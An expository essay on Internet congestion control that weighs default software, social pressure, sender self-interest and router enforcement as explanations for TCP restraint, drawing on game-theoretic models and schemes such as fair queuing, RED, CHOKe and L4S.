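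Reviewers no longer require strict TCP-friendliness. They compare the harm a new algorithm causes with the harm the existing standards cause, counting added delay and packet loss as well as lost bandwidth. Mathis (2023), in *Safe Congestion Control*, had likewise proposed judging algorithms by their potential to harm applications and users. The older requirement had become hard to defend. Brown, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues argued in *On the Future of Congestion Control for the Public Internet* that it would severely limit new designs if everyone followed it, and that bandwidth shares could become very unequal if only some did, which they thought increasingly likely.

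The IETF's sanctions concern publication. If a general-purpose algorithm lacks evidence from Internet-scale use, the IETF can publish it only as "Experimental". Nobody should make an Experimental algorithm a default, and those who deploy one should monitor it and be able to switch it off. The abstract of every specification must state whether the IETF considers the algorithm safe for the Internet. A company that does not want the IETF to publish its algorithm can ignore all of these rules. The IETF can't fine the company, recall its software or disconnect its computers, and Duke and Fairhurst concede that deployment is "not, in fact, gated" by publication.

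CUBIC's history shows that the timing of a standard can matter little. Its inventors described it in a research paper in 2008, and a significant fraction of TCP connections already used it when a draft reached the IETF in 2015. The algorithm that Linux shipped served as the convention for fifteen years, until the IETF put CUBIC on the standards track in 2023.

### Three things called a norm

People who credit a "norm" for restraint may mean a default that nobody changes, a rule people obey because they fear disapproval, or a practice each party keeps up because it believes the others do. A default lasts until someone has a reason and the means to change it. Disapproval restrains only people who care about their reputation and whose conduct others can see. A practice that depends on trusting others to follow it could end as soon as word of cheating spread.

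The evidence for defaults is the strongest. Jacobson's email, written as events unfolded, describes a change that passed from two programmers to an operating system and then to a second vendor. In 1999, Floyd and Fall wrote that all standard TCP implementations had kept within the same limits on increase and decrease since 1988, and they expected the installed base to persist for some time even if the standard changed. Browsers support the same explanation by contrast. Their makers could not easily change the TCP in a user's operating system, but they could choose the number of parallel connections, and many chose four. Parallel connections have other uses, so this does not prove that browser makers meant to take bandwidth from others.

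The best evidence of social pressure is the testimony of people who took part. Floyd and Fall described "unquantifiable social incentives" for designers and vendors not to release products without congestion control, which they considered insufficient. Mathis (2009), in *Rethinking TCP Friendly*, recalled that TCP-friendliness began as an informal IETF policy and became more formal after 1997. Floyd quoted one set of publication criteria that made the pressure explicit. Under those criteria, any reliable multicast protocol (one that sends the same data to many receivers) would face "a great burden of proof" if it was more aggressive than TCP.

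The recent repair of BBR is consistent with such pressure but does not show that the pressure caused it. Independent researchers found that the first version of BBR caused sustained packet loss when several of its flows shared a bottleneck with a small buffer. According to Duke and Fairhurst, later versions fixed this, although the IETF had no power to order a repair. But the lost packets belonged to BBR's own flows, so its developers would have wanted to fix the fault even without criticism.

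There is little direct evidence that belief in others' compliance keeps senders restrained. A TCP sender halves its window after a loss whether or not its competitors do, so such beliefs could affect only the people who write or choose the software. Users would have no basis for them, since, as Floyd and Fall noted, they do not know whom they are competing with. In Floyd's spiral, vendors do watch one another, but departures from the standard have been public knowledge for years. In *Guidelines for Internet Congestion Control at Endpoints*, a draft meant to update or replace RFC 2914, Fairhurst and Welzl (2023) acknowledge that some implementers have chosen approaches that differ from the standard. If restraint had depended on a belief that everyone ran the same algorithm, this knowledge should have set off the spiral. Vendors may still hold the weaker belief that no major rival will ship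 software with no restraint at all.

### Inertia or cooperation

One objection is that a default nobody examines shows only inertia. People who never knew they had a choice have not cooperated, and their behaviour does not predict what they would do if offered a faster setting. This seems true of users, so the long survival of restraint is poor evidence that the Internet's millions of users are public-spirited.

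Defenders of the convention can reply that the makers of the software did make a choice, and that their incentives differ from a user's. In Park's game, Alice gains by dropping her restraint whatever Bob does. But if one company supplies the software for both computers, it cannot give Alice 9 without giving Bob 1, and if it ships the same unrestrained software to both, each gets 3 instead of 5. A company with a large share of the market would therefore see its own customers suffer much of the congestion it caused. On this reply, inertia keeps the arrangement stable, because the software restrains senders by default and very few users ever face the temptation to change it.

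The argument works only while vendors are few and their customers' flows mostly compete with one another. A small vendor whose flows mostly compete with those of other companies is in Alice's position, and so is the author of an application that bypasses the operating system's TCP. The argument also doesn't establish that the first vendors adopted the new code for the network's sake. The IETF's 1989 requirements mention a vendor that installed Jacobson's retransmission timer and found that its use of a 9.6-kilobit line rose from 10% to 90%.

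## The view that restraint serves the sender

Defaults explain why most users never touched their computers' congestion control, but not why the programmers who wrote it left it in. Perhaps they had little to gain by removing it. On this view, restraint lasted where it was close to each sender's best choice, and it should weaken where it is not. Jacobson's test of slow start, which more than doubled the speed of a single connection, fits this view. Restraint is harder to explain this way when a sender shares a link with others and could take some of their capacity.

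### The TCP game

*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) examined whether the Internet would stay stable if every sender were selfish. It treated congestion control as a game between TCP flows. Each flow chooses the amount *a* that it adds to its window every round trip and the fraction *b* of the window that it keeps after a loss. Standard TCP uses *a* = 1 and *b* = ½. A flow's payoff is its goodput, the data it delivers without counting retransmissions. Akella and colleagues used analysis and simulation to find the game's Nash equilibria, then checked how well the network performed there.

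The answer depended on how senders recover from losses. With Reno's loss recovery and drop-tail routers, which drop packets only when the queue is full, the equilibria were reasonably efficient. Newer versions of TCP used selective acknowledgements (SACK), in which the receiver reports exactly which blocks of data have arrived, so the sender can replace several missing packets at once. With SACK, the equilibria were very inefficient, both with drop-tail queues and with random early detection (RED), which drops a growing fraction of arriving packets as the average queue lengthens. Akella and colleagues concluded that the Internet of the past could have survived greedy users but that the Internet of 2002 was vulnerable to them. They proposed a remedy for routers, based on a simple scheme called CHOKe.

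SACK made the difference because it reduced the penalty for losing packets. *Exploring Congestion Control* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) explains that a Reno flow times out and restarts if it loses more than a few packets from one window, while a SACK flow can lose many without restarting. Suppose a flow adds 20 packets to its window every round trip instead of one. When it reaches the limit of the link, it may overshoot by 20 packets and lose most of them. Under Reno, it will probably time out and restart from a window of one packet, losing much of the bandwidth it gained. Under SACK, it resends the missing packets and continues from half its window. If routers mark packets to signal congestion instead of dropping them, a SACK sender faces almost no penalty.

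Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, give the formula for a SACK flow's goodput. If the link's capacity is *C* and the other flows' increases add up to *A*, flow *i* receives

*C* × *aᵢ* / (*A* + *aᵢ*)

With ten standard flows, each gets 10% of the link. If one raises its increase, *aᵢ*, from 1 to 5, its share rises to 5/14, or 36%. This share grows with *aᵢ* whatever the others do, so a selfish flow keeps raising its increase without limit, which amounts to switching congestion control off. If the flows can change only their decrease parameter, *b*, the selfish choice is again to switch congestion control off, by never reducing their windows.

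### The price of a loss

*Patterns of Congestion Collapse* (Kelly, Floyd and Shenker, 2003) assigns an explicit penalty to lost packets. In the simplest version of its model, *n* identical senders share one first-in, first-out link, and each may choose any rate. A sender gains 1 for each packet that arrives and loses *k* for each packet that the router drops.

Suppose the link is overloaded and drops a fraction *p* of packets. One sender transmits an extra packet, which gets through with probability 1 − *p*. If it does, it displaces another packet, and one time in *n* the displaced packet is the sender's own. The sender therefore delivers (1 − *p*)(*n* − 1)/*n* more packets on average, and the remainder of the extra packet counts as an added loss. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the loss rate at which nobody wants to change speed:

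*p* = 1 − (*n*/(*n* − 1)) × (*k*/(1 + *k*))

If *k* is at least *n* − 1, the senders stop before they cause any loss.

| Cost of a lost packet, *k* | 2 senders | 10 senders | 100 senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 90% | 91% |
| 1 | 0 | 44% | 49% |
| 4 | 0 | 11% | 19% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 8% |

Restraint therefore serves a sender when the penalty for each loss, *k*, is large and competitors are few. With two senders, each suffers half of the losses it causes, but one sender among a hundred passes almost all of them on to others. Adding bandwidth doesn't make restraint more worthwhile, because the formula doesn't include the link's capacity. Reno's timeouts penalized losses heavily, as a large *k* does, and SACK reduced that penalty.

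In the model, each sender takes the others' rates as fixed. Real TCP flows slow down when a competitor speeds up, so a greedy sender gains more than the table shows.

### Why SACK did not bring a collapse

According to Christin and colleagues, SACK and NewReno, a version of TCP with similar equilibria, carried the overwhelming majority of Internet traffic by 2004. Congestion control should have disappeared if senders had followed their incentives. It didn't, so the strictest form of the claim that senders act selfishly is wrong.

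Akella and colleagues had suggested that users might find it technically difficult to change their machines' behaviour. Christin and colleagues captured this idea with a looser kind of equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its choice. If *n* flows all use the standard increase of 1, a sender that can raise its own increase by at most *K* gains less than *CK*/*n*, where *C* is the link's capacity. With 1,000 flows and *K* = 4, the gain is under 0.4% of that capacity. A user might reasonably decide not to alter an operating system for so small a gain.

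But 0.4% of the link is a large gain for a sender that had only 0.1% of it. On a 1 Gbps link, the sender's rate would rise from 1 Mbps to almost 5 Mbps. The argument works only if changing the software is more trouble than a nearly fivefold increase in speed is worth. For most users in 2004 it probably was, but then the explanation is again that defaults are hard to change. Vendors didn't face that obstacle, because a vendor could make the change once for millions of machines.

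Christin and colleagues also raised the objection that perfect rationality, though doubtful for people, is a more reasonable assumption for automated agents. TCP senders are automated, but each one only follows a rule that a programmer chose and doesn't search for one that would serve it better.

### The connection game

Users can also open parallel connections without changing TCP, as many browsers did. Download programs such as FlashGet do the same, and Zhang, Towsley and Gong had them in mind in *TCP Connection Game* (2005). In their game, every connection runs standard TCP, and each user chooses only how many to open.

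All the connections cross the same bottleneck and suffer the same loss rate, so they all have about the same average window *W*. A connection with round-trip time *R* then delivers *W*/*R*. If there are *m* users, and user *i* has *nᵢ* connections with round-trip time *Rᵢ*, the deliveries must add up to the capacity of the link:

*W* × (*n*₁/*R*₁ + … + *nₘ*/*Rₘ*) = *C*

Solving for *W* gives user *i* a total of

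*C* × (*nᵢ*/*Rᵢ*) / (*n*₁/*R*₁ + … + *nₘ*/*Rₘ*)

When round-trip times are equal, they cancel, and user *i*'s fraction of the link is *nᵢ* / (*n*₁ + … + *nₘ*). If nine users open one connection each and a tenth opens four, the tenth gets 4/13 of the link, or 31%, instead of 10%, and each of the others drops to 7.7%. A user always gains by adding a connection, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to open as many as the software allows. If that maximum is four for everyone, each of the ten users gets 10% again.

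In this game, a sender can get around the protection that Akella and colleagues found in Reno with drop-tail queues. A single flow that sends too aggressively does worse under Reno, but a sender that opens four flows, each following the standard rules, can get more bandwidth than it could with one aggressive flow.

The ten users have lost little by opening four connections each. The link is still full and delivers as much as before, but it drops more of the packets sent to it. Each connection now runs at a quarter of its former rate, and since TCP's rate varies with 1/√*p*, the loss rate *p* must be about sixteen times higher, so 0.1% would become 1.6%.

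To measure this waste, Zhang and colleagues used the price of anarchy, a ratio that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, had proposed as a way to judge systems whose users do not cooperate. Park's example compared throughputs, so selfish play gave a figure below 1. Zhang and colleagues compared costs, so here a worse outcome gives a larger figure. To deliver *C* packets at loss rate *p*, the senders have to transmit *C*/(1 − *p*). The best case is one connection per user, and the price of anarchy is

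(1 − *p* with one connection each) / (1 − *p* at equilibrium)

In the example, the price of anarchy is 0.999/0.984, or about 1.015, so the users transmit 1.5% more packets than they need to. If the equilibrium loss rate were 50%, it would be about 2, and at 90% about 10. As the number of connections allowed to each user grows without limit, the loss rate approaches 1 and the price of anarchy has no upper bound. Loss rates this high require enormous numbers of connections.

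The bound returns when sending has a cost. Suppose a user pays *w*, between 0 and 1, for each unit sent. A user who sends at total rate *x* then has a net gain of

*x* × (1 − *p* − *w*)

At any loss rate above 1 − *w*, sending more only increases the user's losses. Zhang and colleagues proved that the equilibrium loss rate stays below this level, so the price of anarchy is less than 1/*w*. Users transmit at most 43% more than necessary if *w* is 0.7, but could transmit almost ten times as much as necessary if it is 0.1.

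A cost for sending also makes the outcome fairer. Users on long paths open proportionally more connections, which cancels TCP's usual bias towards short round trips and gives everyone the same throughput. But users may still show little restraint. In one two-user example, each opened about 661 connections at equilibrium.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that sending costs may partly explain why multiple connections would not lead to congestion collapse. They interpreted *w* as either the user's own expense or the user's concern for the network. Only the first supports a selfish account of restraint, but someone with a flat-rate subscription and an idle processor pays very little to send another packet.

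Price-of-anarchy figures describe the worst equilibrium, which may not be durable. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) points out that agents sometimes need little inducement to leave such an equilibrium for the best outcome. The connection game without sending costs is not one of those cases. If ten users have opened a hundred connections each, one who goes back to a single connection cuts their share of the link from 10% to 0.1%.

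### Queues that yield no equilibrium

The senders in the connection game still use TCP. *Oblivious AQM and Nash Equilibria*, by Dutta, Goel and Heidemann, removes that restriction and lets each sender transmit random traffic at any average rate. Each sender tries only to maximize its goodput, and the routers are "oblivious", meaning they do not check which flow a packet belongs to.

Dutta and colleagues proved that neither drop-tail nor RED has a Nash equilibrium under these conditions. A sender can always gain by transmitting faster, so the senders' rates never settle.

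Suppose *n* senders transmit at equal rates, and one of them raises its rate by 1%. The total load rises by only 1/*n* of 1%. For the sender to gain nothing, the fraction of its packets that survive has to fall by 1%, which is *n*% for each 1% of extra load. On a heavily overloaded drop-tail link, the surviving fraction is the capacity divided by the load, so it falls by only about 1% for each 1% of extra load. That would restrain a lone sender but not two. Under RED, the surviving fraction also falls too little.

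A router that dropped packets more steeply could in principle make restraint worthwhile. Dutta and colleagues designed a variant of RED that produced an equilibrium, but use of the link at that equilibrium fell towards zero as the number of senders grew. Their second design, EN-AQM, produced an equilibrium with guaranteed limits on loss and a minimum goodput. Yet under any oblivious scheme, the equilibrium becomes highly sensitive to the number of senders as more join, and selfish senders would struggle to find it.

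The apparent contradiction between these results and the reasonably efficient drop-tail equilibria in the TCP game comes from how each model penalizes loss. In the TCP game, a Reno flow that loses several packets may also lose time to a timeout, whereas Dutta's senders lose only the packet.

### Senders without congestion control

*A mathematical model for the TCP Tragedy of the Commons* (López, del Rey Almansa and colleagues, 2005) examines how bad the final state of a network would be if its hosts defected one by one until none showed restraint. The model divides time into slots, and the link carries one packet per slot. Each of *N* cooperating hosts transmits in one slot out of every *N*. A defector ignores this schedule and transmits in each slot with probability *q*.

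In the first version of the model, every packet that enters the router is useful. Total greed (*q* = 1) then costs nothing. The link is always busy, and each defector gets 1/*N* of it, exactly as under cooperation. López and colleagues thought this unrealistic and added duplicates. The router now holds *m* packets, and a defector keeps sending copies of the same packet until one arrives. If all hosts transmit in every slot, each one delivers

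1 / (*N* + *m*)

useful packets per slot. With 25 hosts and room for 10 packets, this is 1/35 instead of 1/25, so duplicates waste 29% of the link. Larger queues waste more, as in Nagle's account of congestion collapse.

A host that keeps cooperating while the other 24 defect gets only 1/*N*², or 1/625. By defecting too, it can raise its rate almost eighteenfold. In this model, restraint is in the group's interest but never in the individual host's.

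López and colleagues then simulated 25 hosts with a realistic TCP. The defectors ran a modified version whose window never shrank and whose retransmission timer was fixed at 200 milliseconds, shorter than the round-trip time under congestion. The results followed the same pattern as the model.

The waste in this model comes from duplicates, which don't benefit the defector once the first copy is in the queue. A selfish but competent programmer would avoid them, for example by using fountain codes. These let a receiver rebuild a file from any sufficiently large set of coded packets, so the sender never has to replace a particular lost one. *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control* points out that an application that tolerates the losses from over-sending has little to gain by conforming.

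*Is the "Law of the Jungle" Sustainable for the Internet?* (Bonald, Feuillet and Proutière, 2009) models the extreme case, in which every source transmits at its maximum rate and recovers from losses with an ideal code of this kind. Transfers begin at random times and end when the data has arrived. Bonald and colleagues measured efficiency as the greatest load the network could sustain, and found that congestion collapse generally did not occur. Efficiency stayed above 90% for most network layouts, provided each source's maximum rate was one or two orders of magnitude below the capacity of the links.

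The number of senders needed to overload a shared link depends on the capacity of their own connections. If each source's access line has a hundredth of the link's capacity, more than a hundred sources must be active at once before the link overflows. A server whose connection is as fast as the link can overload it with only one other sender active.

If Bonald and colleagues are right, the Internet's survival is weaker evidence of restraint than it appears, since a network of unrestrained senders that used good coding might also have survived. Their result also removes one selfish reason for restraint, because lost packets do little harm to a sender with good coding.

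### When obeying is the best choice

A protocol is incentive compatible if each participant does best by following it. Godfrey, Schapira and colleagues (2010) found in *Incentive compatibility and dynamics of congestion control* that congestion control can have this property and also waste no capacity. The result holds if the senders run one of a family of protocols called Probing Increase Educated Decrease and the routers use either strict priority queuing, which always serves the higher-priority flow first, or weighted fair queuing, which gives each flow a set proportion of the link.

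Weighted fair queuing requires a router to process each flow separately, so Godfrey and colleagues asked whether a simpler router could achieve the same result. They found that no router policy meeting a certain "locality" condition can guarantee both efficiency and incentive compatibility. EN-AQM did yield an efficient equilibrium without separating flows, but in a model with a single queue. In a network with several routers, Godfrey and colleagues found that feedback between routers can produce complicated behaviour even when all senders transmit at fixed rates.

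### What the models leave out

Most of these games assume long flows. Zhang and colleagues give each user infinite data to send, and the formula for SACK describes a steady state. A flow that finishes during slow start never uses its values of *a* and *b*, so it gains nothing by changing them. The finding that senders would switch congestion control off applies only to flows that last long enough to compete. Of the analyses discussed here, only Bonald and colleagues' models transfers that start and finish.

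The assumption of a single bottleneck affects the estimated damage from greed more than it affects each sender's incentive to be greedy. Greed on a single link wastes none of its capacity, so Zhang and colleagues had to count the senders' wasted effort instead of lost throughput. On paths with several congested links, like the one in Floyd's simulation, general greed would do far more damage than the 1.5% in the example of ten users. Each of the ten users would still want four connections, because each compares their own throughput with and without the extra three.

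Users also care about delay, not only throughput. A video call suffers if a long queue delays its packets, even when all of them arrive. *A Packet Dropping Mechanism for Efficient Operation of M/M/1 Queues* (2011) shows that senders' own dislike of delay does not restrain them enough. When each user balances throughput against delay, the price of anarchy still grows at least in proportion to the number of users, because every packet delays other people's traffic as well as the sender's own.

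A simple router can do better, however, when senders also care about delay. If it randomly drops packets with a probability that rises linearly with the total arrival rate, much as RED's drop probability rises with queue length, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Users reach it by repeatedly choosing their best response to one another, and the outcome can come arbitrarily close to the best possible. Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that RED can't bring selfish senders to an equilibrium therefore depends on the assumption that senders care only about goodput, as bulk downloads do.

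## The view that routers must enforce sharing

In most of the games above, selfish senders did damage because routers treated every packet alike. Advocates of enforcement want routers to divide each link among the senders instead. A sender then couldn't gain capacity by sending more, and the network would no longer depend on the goodwill of whoever wrote the sender's software.

Shenker argued in *Making Greed Work in Networks* that a network should not rely on cooperation, even if most users are willing to cooperate. Cooperation requires one algorithm that everybody accepts, and such an algorithm would lag behind the needs of new applications. It would also require advance information about how each user values speed against delay, but users can often say only whether performance has improved in the last few minutes. Finally, it would be vulnerable to cheating, which for Shenker included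 even the innocent habit of opening several TCP connections at once.

Demers and colleagues added that faulty hardware or software can break a rule even when everyone accepts it. The ARPANET host that cut Ford off for several hours in 1983 did so because of a bug, despite its owner's good intentions.

### A queue for each sender

Nagle proposed that a router keep a separate queue for each source host on each outgoing link. The router takes one packet from each queue in turn and skips the empty ones. A host that sends faster only lengthens its own queue. If it floods the router, its packets may wait so long that they all expire, while other hosts' packets still get through. A host's best strategy is to keep exactly one packet waiting at each router, because it then never misses a turn and its packets wait as little as possible. If every host does this, the queues stay between one and two packets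 long.

Taking turns by packet favours hosts with long packets. A host that sends 1,500-byte packets would get three times the bandwidth of one that sends 500-byte packets. Demers and colleagues corrected this by imagining a router that sends one bit from each queue in turn. A real router has to send whole packets, but it can calculate the round in which each packet would have finished. If *R* is the number of rounds completed when a packet of size *P* arrives, its finishing number is

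*F* = max(*F* of the same sender's previous packet, *R*) + *P*

The router always sends the packet with the smallest *F* next. If packets from both hosts arrive in round 0 and their lengths are counted in bytes, the long packet has a finishing number of 1,500, and the first three short ones have 500, 1,000 and 1,500. The router therefore sends three short packets for each long one, and the hosts get equal bandwidth. The amount each host has sent never differs from the bit-by-bit ideal by more than one maximum-size packet.

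This method, fair queuing, produces a max-min fair allocation. No sender gets more capacity than it tries to use, and the smallest share is as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Suppose senders A, B and C send at rates of 2, 4 and 10 over a link of capacity 9. An equal split would give them 3 each, but A uses only 2, so B and C divide the remaining 7 and get 3.5 each. A FIFO queue would give the three senders about 1.1, 2.3 and 5.6. Under fair queuing, C gets 3.5 whether it halves its rate to 5 or raises it to 100, so it loses nothing by slowing down until it sends less than its fair share.

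Demers and colleagues simulated the case that Jacobson's 1988 tests had left out, in which restrained senders share a link with unrestrained ones. Two file transfers used Jacobson and Karels's algorithms, and two used older software with a fixed window. The older software got more throughput with a FIFO router, but the new software got more with a fair-queuing router. An owner who installed the new code would therefore have lost throughput on the FIFO network and gained it on the fair-queuing network.

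In another simulation, a source with no flow control sent at twice the link's rate. Under FIFO, it almost completely shut out a file transfer and an interactive session. Under fair queuing, both got their fair shares. The flooding source got much less than its share, because the router counted dropped packets against that share.

Fair queuing also shortens the wait for light users. When three file transfers keep 15 packets in a FIFO queue, an occasional packet from an interactive session waits for about 14.5 packets to go out, compared with about 1.5 under fair queuing.

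### What Shenker proved

Shenker's model has one router and *N* users, who send packets at random times. Each user chooses an average sending rate, *r*, and experiences congestion, *c*, which is the average number of its packets at the router. Users prefer a higher *r* and a lower *c*, but they may weigh the two differently. Each user adjusts *r* selfishly, and the designer controls only the router's rule for serving packets.

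If *r* is a fraction of the link's capacity, FIFO gives user *i*

*cᵢ* = *rᵢ* / (1 − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ))

so each user's queue grows when anyone sends more. Shenker compared FIFO with a rule called Fair Share. The router gives top priority to all the slowest user's packets and to an equal amount of traffic from everyone else. The next slowest user's remaining packets get second priority, along with an equal amount from each faster user, and so on. Whatever the fastest user sends beyond everyone else's rate goes last.

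Shenker's formulas give these average queues for three users who send at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and then for the same users after the fastest speeds up to 0.6:

| | First user (0.1) | Second user (0.2) | Fastest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO, fastest at 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| FIFO, fastest at 0.6 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Fair Share, fastest at 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 3.43 |
| Fair Share, fastest at 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 8.43 |

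The total queue is the same under both rules. When the fastest user speeds up, the other two users' queues double under FIFO, whereas under Fair Share all the extra waiting falls on the fastest user.

Shenker studied a broad class of queueing rules under which sending more lengthens a user's own queue and never shortens anyone else's. He proved that no rule in this class can guarantee an efficient outcome among selfish users, where efficient means that no change could help one user without hurting another. The selfish outcome is never efficient under FIFO, but it is efficient under Fair Share if all users have the same preferences.

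Fair Share does guarantee other properties. It always has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and users can reach it by simple trial and error. A sophisticated user who anticipates how the others will react does no better than a naive one. No user who has chosen its own best rate would prefer another user's combination of rate and queue. A user's queue is never longer than it would be if all *N* users sent at that user's rate, however much the others send. FIFO guarantees none of these properties. In one of Shenker's examples, three or more identical users under FIFO who adjust their rates simultaneously overshoot further each time. Within the same class, apart from a technical condition, Fair Share is the only rule with any of these properties.

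The proofs concern a single router, and Shenker called Fair Share only "similar in spirit" to fair queuing. They support the idea that a router can make selfish adjustment relatively harmless, with some loss of efficiency, but they don't establish this for a network of fair queues.

### Who counts as one sender

The designer of a router that gives each sender an equal share has to define what counts as a sender. Nagle treated each source host as one sender, and noted that a malicious host could put many false source addresses on its packets and collect a share for each. He called this an attack on the network and left it to security specialists.

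Demers and colleagues considered several ways for a router to divide capacity. If each source host gets a share, a busy file server gets no more than a single workstation. If each destination gets a share, a broken or malicious source can use up a receiver's share with unwanted packets. If each program on a host gets a share, people will run more programs. Demers and colleagues chose to give a share to each pair of source and destination. A malicious source can still crowd out other traffic by sending packets to many destinations, though it gets no useful work done that way.

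When routers allocate shares by individual flow, users have almost as much incentive to open extra connections as before, because a user with four connections gets four shares. Bob Briscoe, a network researcher, later objected that flows are the wrong unit altogether.

The router could instead give some senders more turns than others, which would solve the file server's problem. Demers and colleagues thought this would be technically easy, but wrote that "the truly vexing problem is the politics of assigning the priorities".

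### Packets that die on a later link

Fair queues protect senders from one another at a router, but they don't stop packets from using capacity on one link before a router drops them at the next. In Floyd's simulation of this kind of collapse, a single UDP flow displaced almost all the useful traffic. Floyd and Fall found that round-robin service largely prevented this by limiting the UDP flow to a quarter of the shared link.

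They then reversed the mix, with one TCP flow and three UDP flows. Useful traffic fell to 10% of normal under FIFO and to 35% under round robin. Under round robin, the three UDP flows took three quarters of the shared link, but the final link could carry only about 9% as much traffic as the shared link. Adding the TCP flow's quarter brings the useful traffic to roughly a third of the shared link's capacity. With more unresponsive flows, the useful fraction drops further. Floyd and Fall pointed out that the waste would be essentially the same if the UDP sender had reserved and paid for its capacity on the shared link.

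Floyd and Fall concluded that senders have to slow down when most of their packets are lost, unless the network admits packets only when the whole path has room for them. They therefore wanted routers to give senders a reason to slow down by finding and restricting misbehaving high-bandwidth flows during congestion. A router could estimate each flow's rate from a sample of recently dropped packets, and Floyd and Fall proposed three tests for deciding which flows to restrict.

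One test checks whether a flow is TCP-friendly, meaning that it sends no faster than TCP's maximum rate. The router calculates that maximum with a formula, using the largest common packet size and the link's overall loss rate. The router can't measure the flow's round-trip time, so it uses the smallest possible value, twice the delay of its own link. With 1,500-byte packets, a 1% loss rate and a link delay of 10 milliseconds, the limit is 7.3 Mbps. If the flow's real round-trip time is 100 milliseconds, its TCP-friendly rate is only 1.5 Mbps, so it could send at almost five times that rate and still pass. On links with very short delays, the limit is so high that few flows exceed it.

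The router looks for unresponsive flows by checking whether a flow slows down as losses rise. A fourfold rise in the loss rate should halve a TCP flow's sending rate. Floyd and Fall suggested restricting a flow if the loss rate had more than quadrupled and the flow still sent at over 90% of its earlier rate. The test doesn't work while the loss rate is steady, although the router could deliberately drop more of one flow's packets and measure the response. If routers used only this test, a sender could start much too fast, slow down when losses rose, and still keep a larger share than its competitors.

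The remaining test identifies flows that use a disproportionate share of bandwidth. The router flags a flow that exceeds two thresholds. The first is a share of the traffic equal to ln(3*n*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of flows that have recently lost packets. This is 34% for 10 flows and 5.7% for 100. The second is a rate that falls as losses rise, so the router allows more inequality when congestion is mild. An ordinary TCP flow with a short round trip can fail this test without breaking any rule, so Floyd and Fall recommended slowing such a flow no further than the rate of the fastest unrestricted flow.

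This works only where misbehaviour is rare. Floyd and Fall intended the tests to catch a few offenders among many compliant senders, and said the tests could not replace the senders' own congestion control.

### One queue with selective drops

Demers and colleagues did not know whether anyone could build fair-queuing routers fast enough for optical fibre, or sell them at a reasonable price. Other designers therefore kept the single FIFO queue and changed the rule for dropping packets.

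*Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1993) introduced RED, the best-known form of active queue management. A RED router keeps a running average of its queue length and compares it with two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, it accepts every packet. Between the two, it drops or marks each arriving packet with a probability that rises with the average. Above the upper threshold, it drops or marks every arriving packet. Senders get an early signal to slow down, and a short burst causes few drops or marks because it hardly changes the average.

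RED drops about the same fraction of every flow's packets, so it doesn't stop a sender that ignores the signal. Pan, Prabhakar and Psounis, in *CHOKe*, added a step that needs no record of individual flows:

1. If the average queue is below the lower threshold, the router accepts the arriving packet.
2. Otherwise, it picks a packet at random from the queue and compares the two.
3. If both belong to the same flow, it drops both.
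4. If they belong to different flows, it leaves the queued packet in place and treats the new one as RED would.

A flow that fills 40% of the queue has a 40% chance of a match each time one of its packets arrives, and it loses two packets with each match. A flow with 1% of the queue rarely matches.

Pan and colleagues simulated 32 TCP flows and one UDP flow on a 1 Mbps link, with the UDP flow sending at 2 Mbps. Under RED, the UDP flow took more than 95% of the link. Under CHOKe, it got about 250 kbps, and the TCP flows' combined throughput rose from 50 to 750 kbps. An equal share would have been about 30 kbps, so the unresponsive flow still got roughly eight times what fair queuing would have given it.

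Tang, Wang and Low proved in *Understanding CHOKe* that with many TCP flows, an unresponsive flow's share peaks at 1/(*e* + 1), or 26.9% of the link. The flow reaches this peak when it sends slightly faster than the link's capacity, and its share falls towards zero if it sends much faster. CHOKe therefore limits extreme flooding, but a selfish sender that finds the peak can still get a far larger share than a restrained one. Several unresponsive flows at once weaken the protection, so the router then has to compare each arriving packet with more than one queued packet.

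### Enforcement in use

Fair queuing did become practical on home routers. FQ-CoDel, which is part of Linux, sorts flows into 1,024 queues by default and serves them in turn, counting bytes rather than packets. It also starts dropping or marking packets in any queue where the wait has stayed above 5 milliseconds for about a tenth of a second. CAKE, a later Linux scheduler, can divide the link first among the devices in a home and then among each device's flows, so that a laptop with thirty connections gets no more than a phone with one. Both schedulers work only if the queue builds up in the home router, so for downloads the router usually has to limit traffic to slightly below the line's speed.

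Internet providers also enforce shares among their customers. They typically cap each access line at the rate the customer pays for, whether or not the network is congested. In cable networks, many homes share the equipment at the provider's end. Brown and colleagues say this equipment limits each home to its contracted rate and then applies some form of weighted isolation between homes. An aggressive algorithm in one house may then take bandwidth mainly from other devices in the same house. Where providers do this, fair sharing between neighbours is weak evidence that their software limits its own sending rate.

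A newer service called L4S (low latency, low loss and scalable throughput) depends more on the sender. A sender sets a code in its packet headers to claim a place in a separate, very short queue. The router marks packets in that queue as soon as a small backlog forms, and the sender is supposed to slow down in proportion to the fraction of marked packets. The IETF published the main specifications as Experimental in 2023, and Comcast began offering the service to home customers in 2025.

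Engineers disagreed about how to handle a sender that uses the short queue but ignores the congestion marks, which delays everyone else in that queue. Supporters of fair queuing wanted the router to isolate each flow instead of trusting a label that any sender can set. The designers of L4S replied that unresponsive senders can already harm others in an ordinary queue, and that operators can add protection if they need it. The IETF left such protection optional. The cable industry's version of L4S can score each flow by how much it contributes to the queue and move packets from the highest-scoring flows to the ordinary queue.

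*Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2024) criticizes L4S on other grounds. L4S separates two classes of traffic but still prescribes how senders in one of them must behave, so a sender's algorithm still matters.

### Shares that follow payments

Recursive Congestion Shares (RCS) is a proposal to make a flow's bandwidth independent of the congestion control algorithm that it or any competitor uses. Per-flow fair queuing comes close to this, but networks don't sell service to individual flows. A household or company pays a provider for access, and that provider may pay a larger one to carry the traffic further. Under RCS, these agreements also determine how routers divide a congested link.

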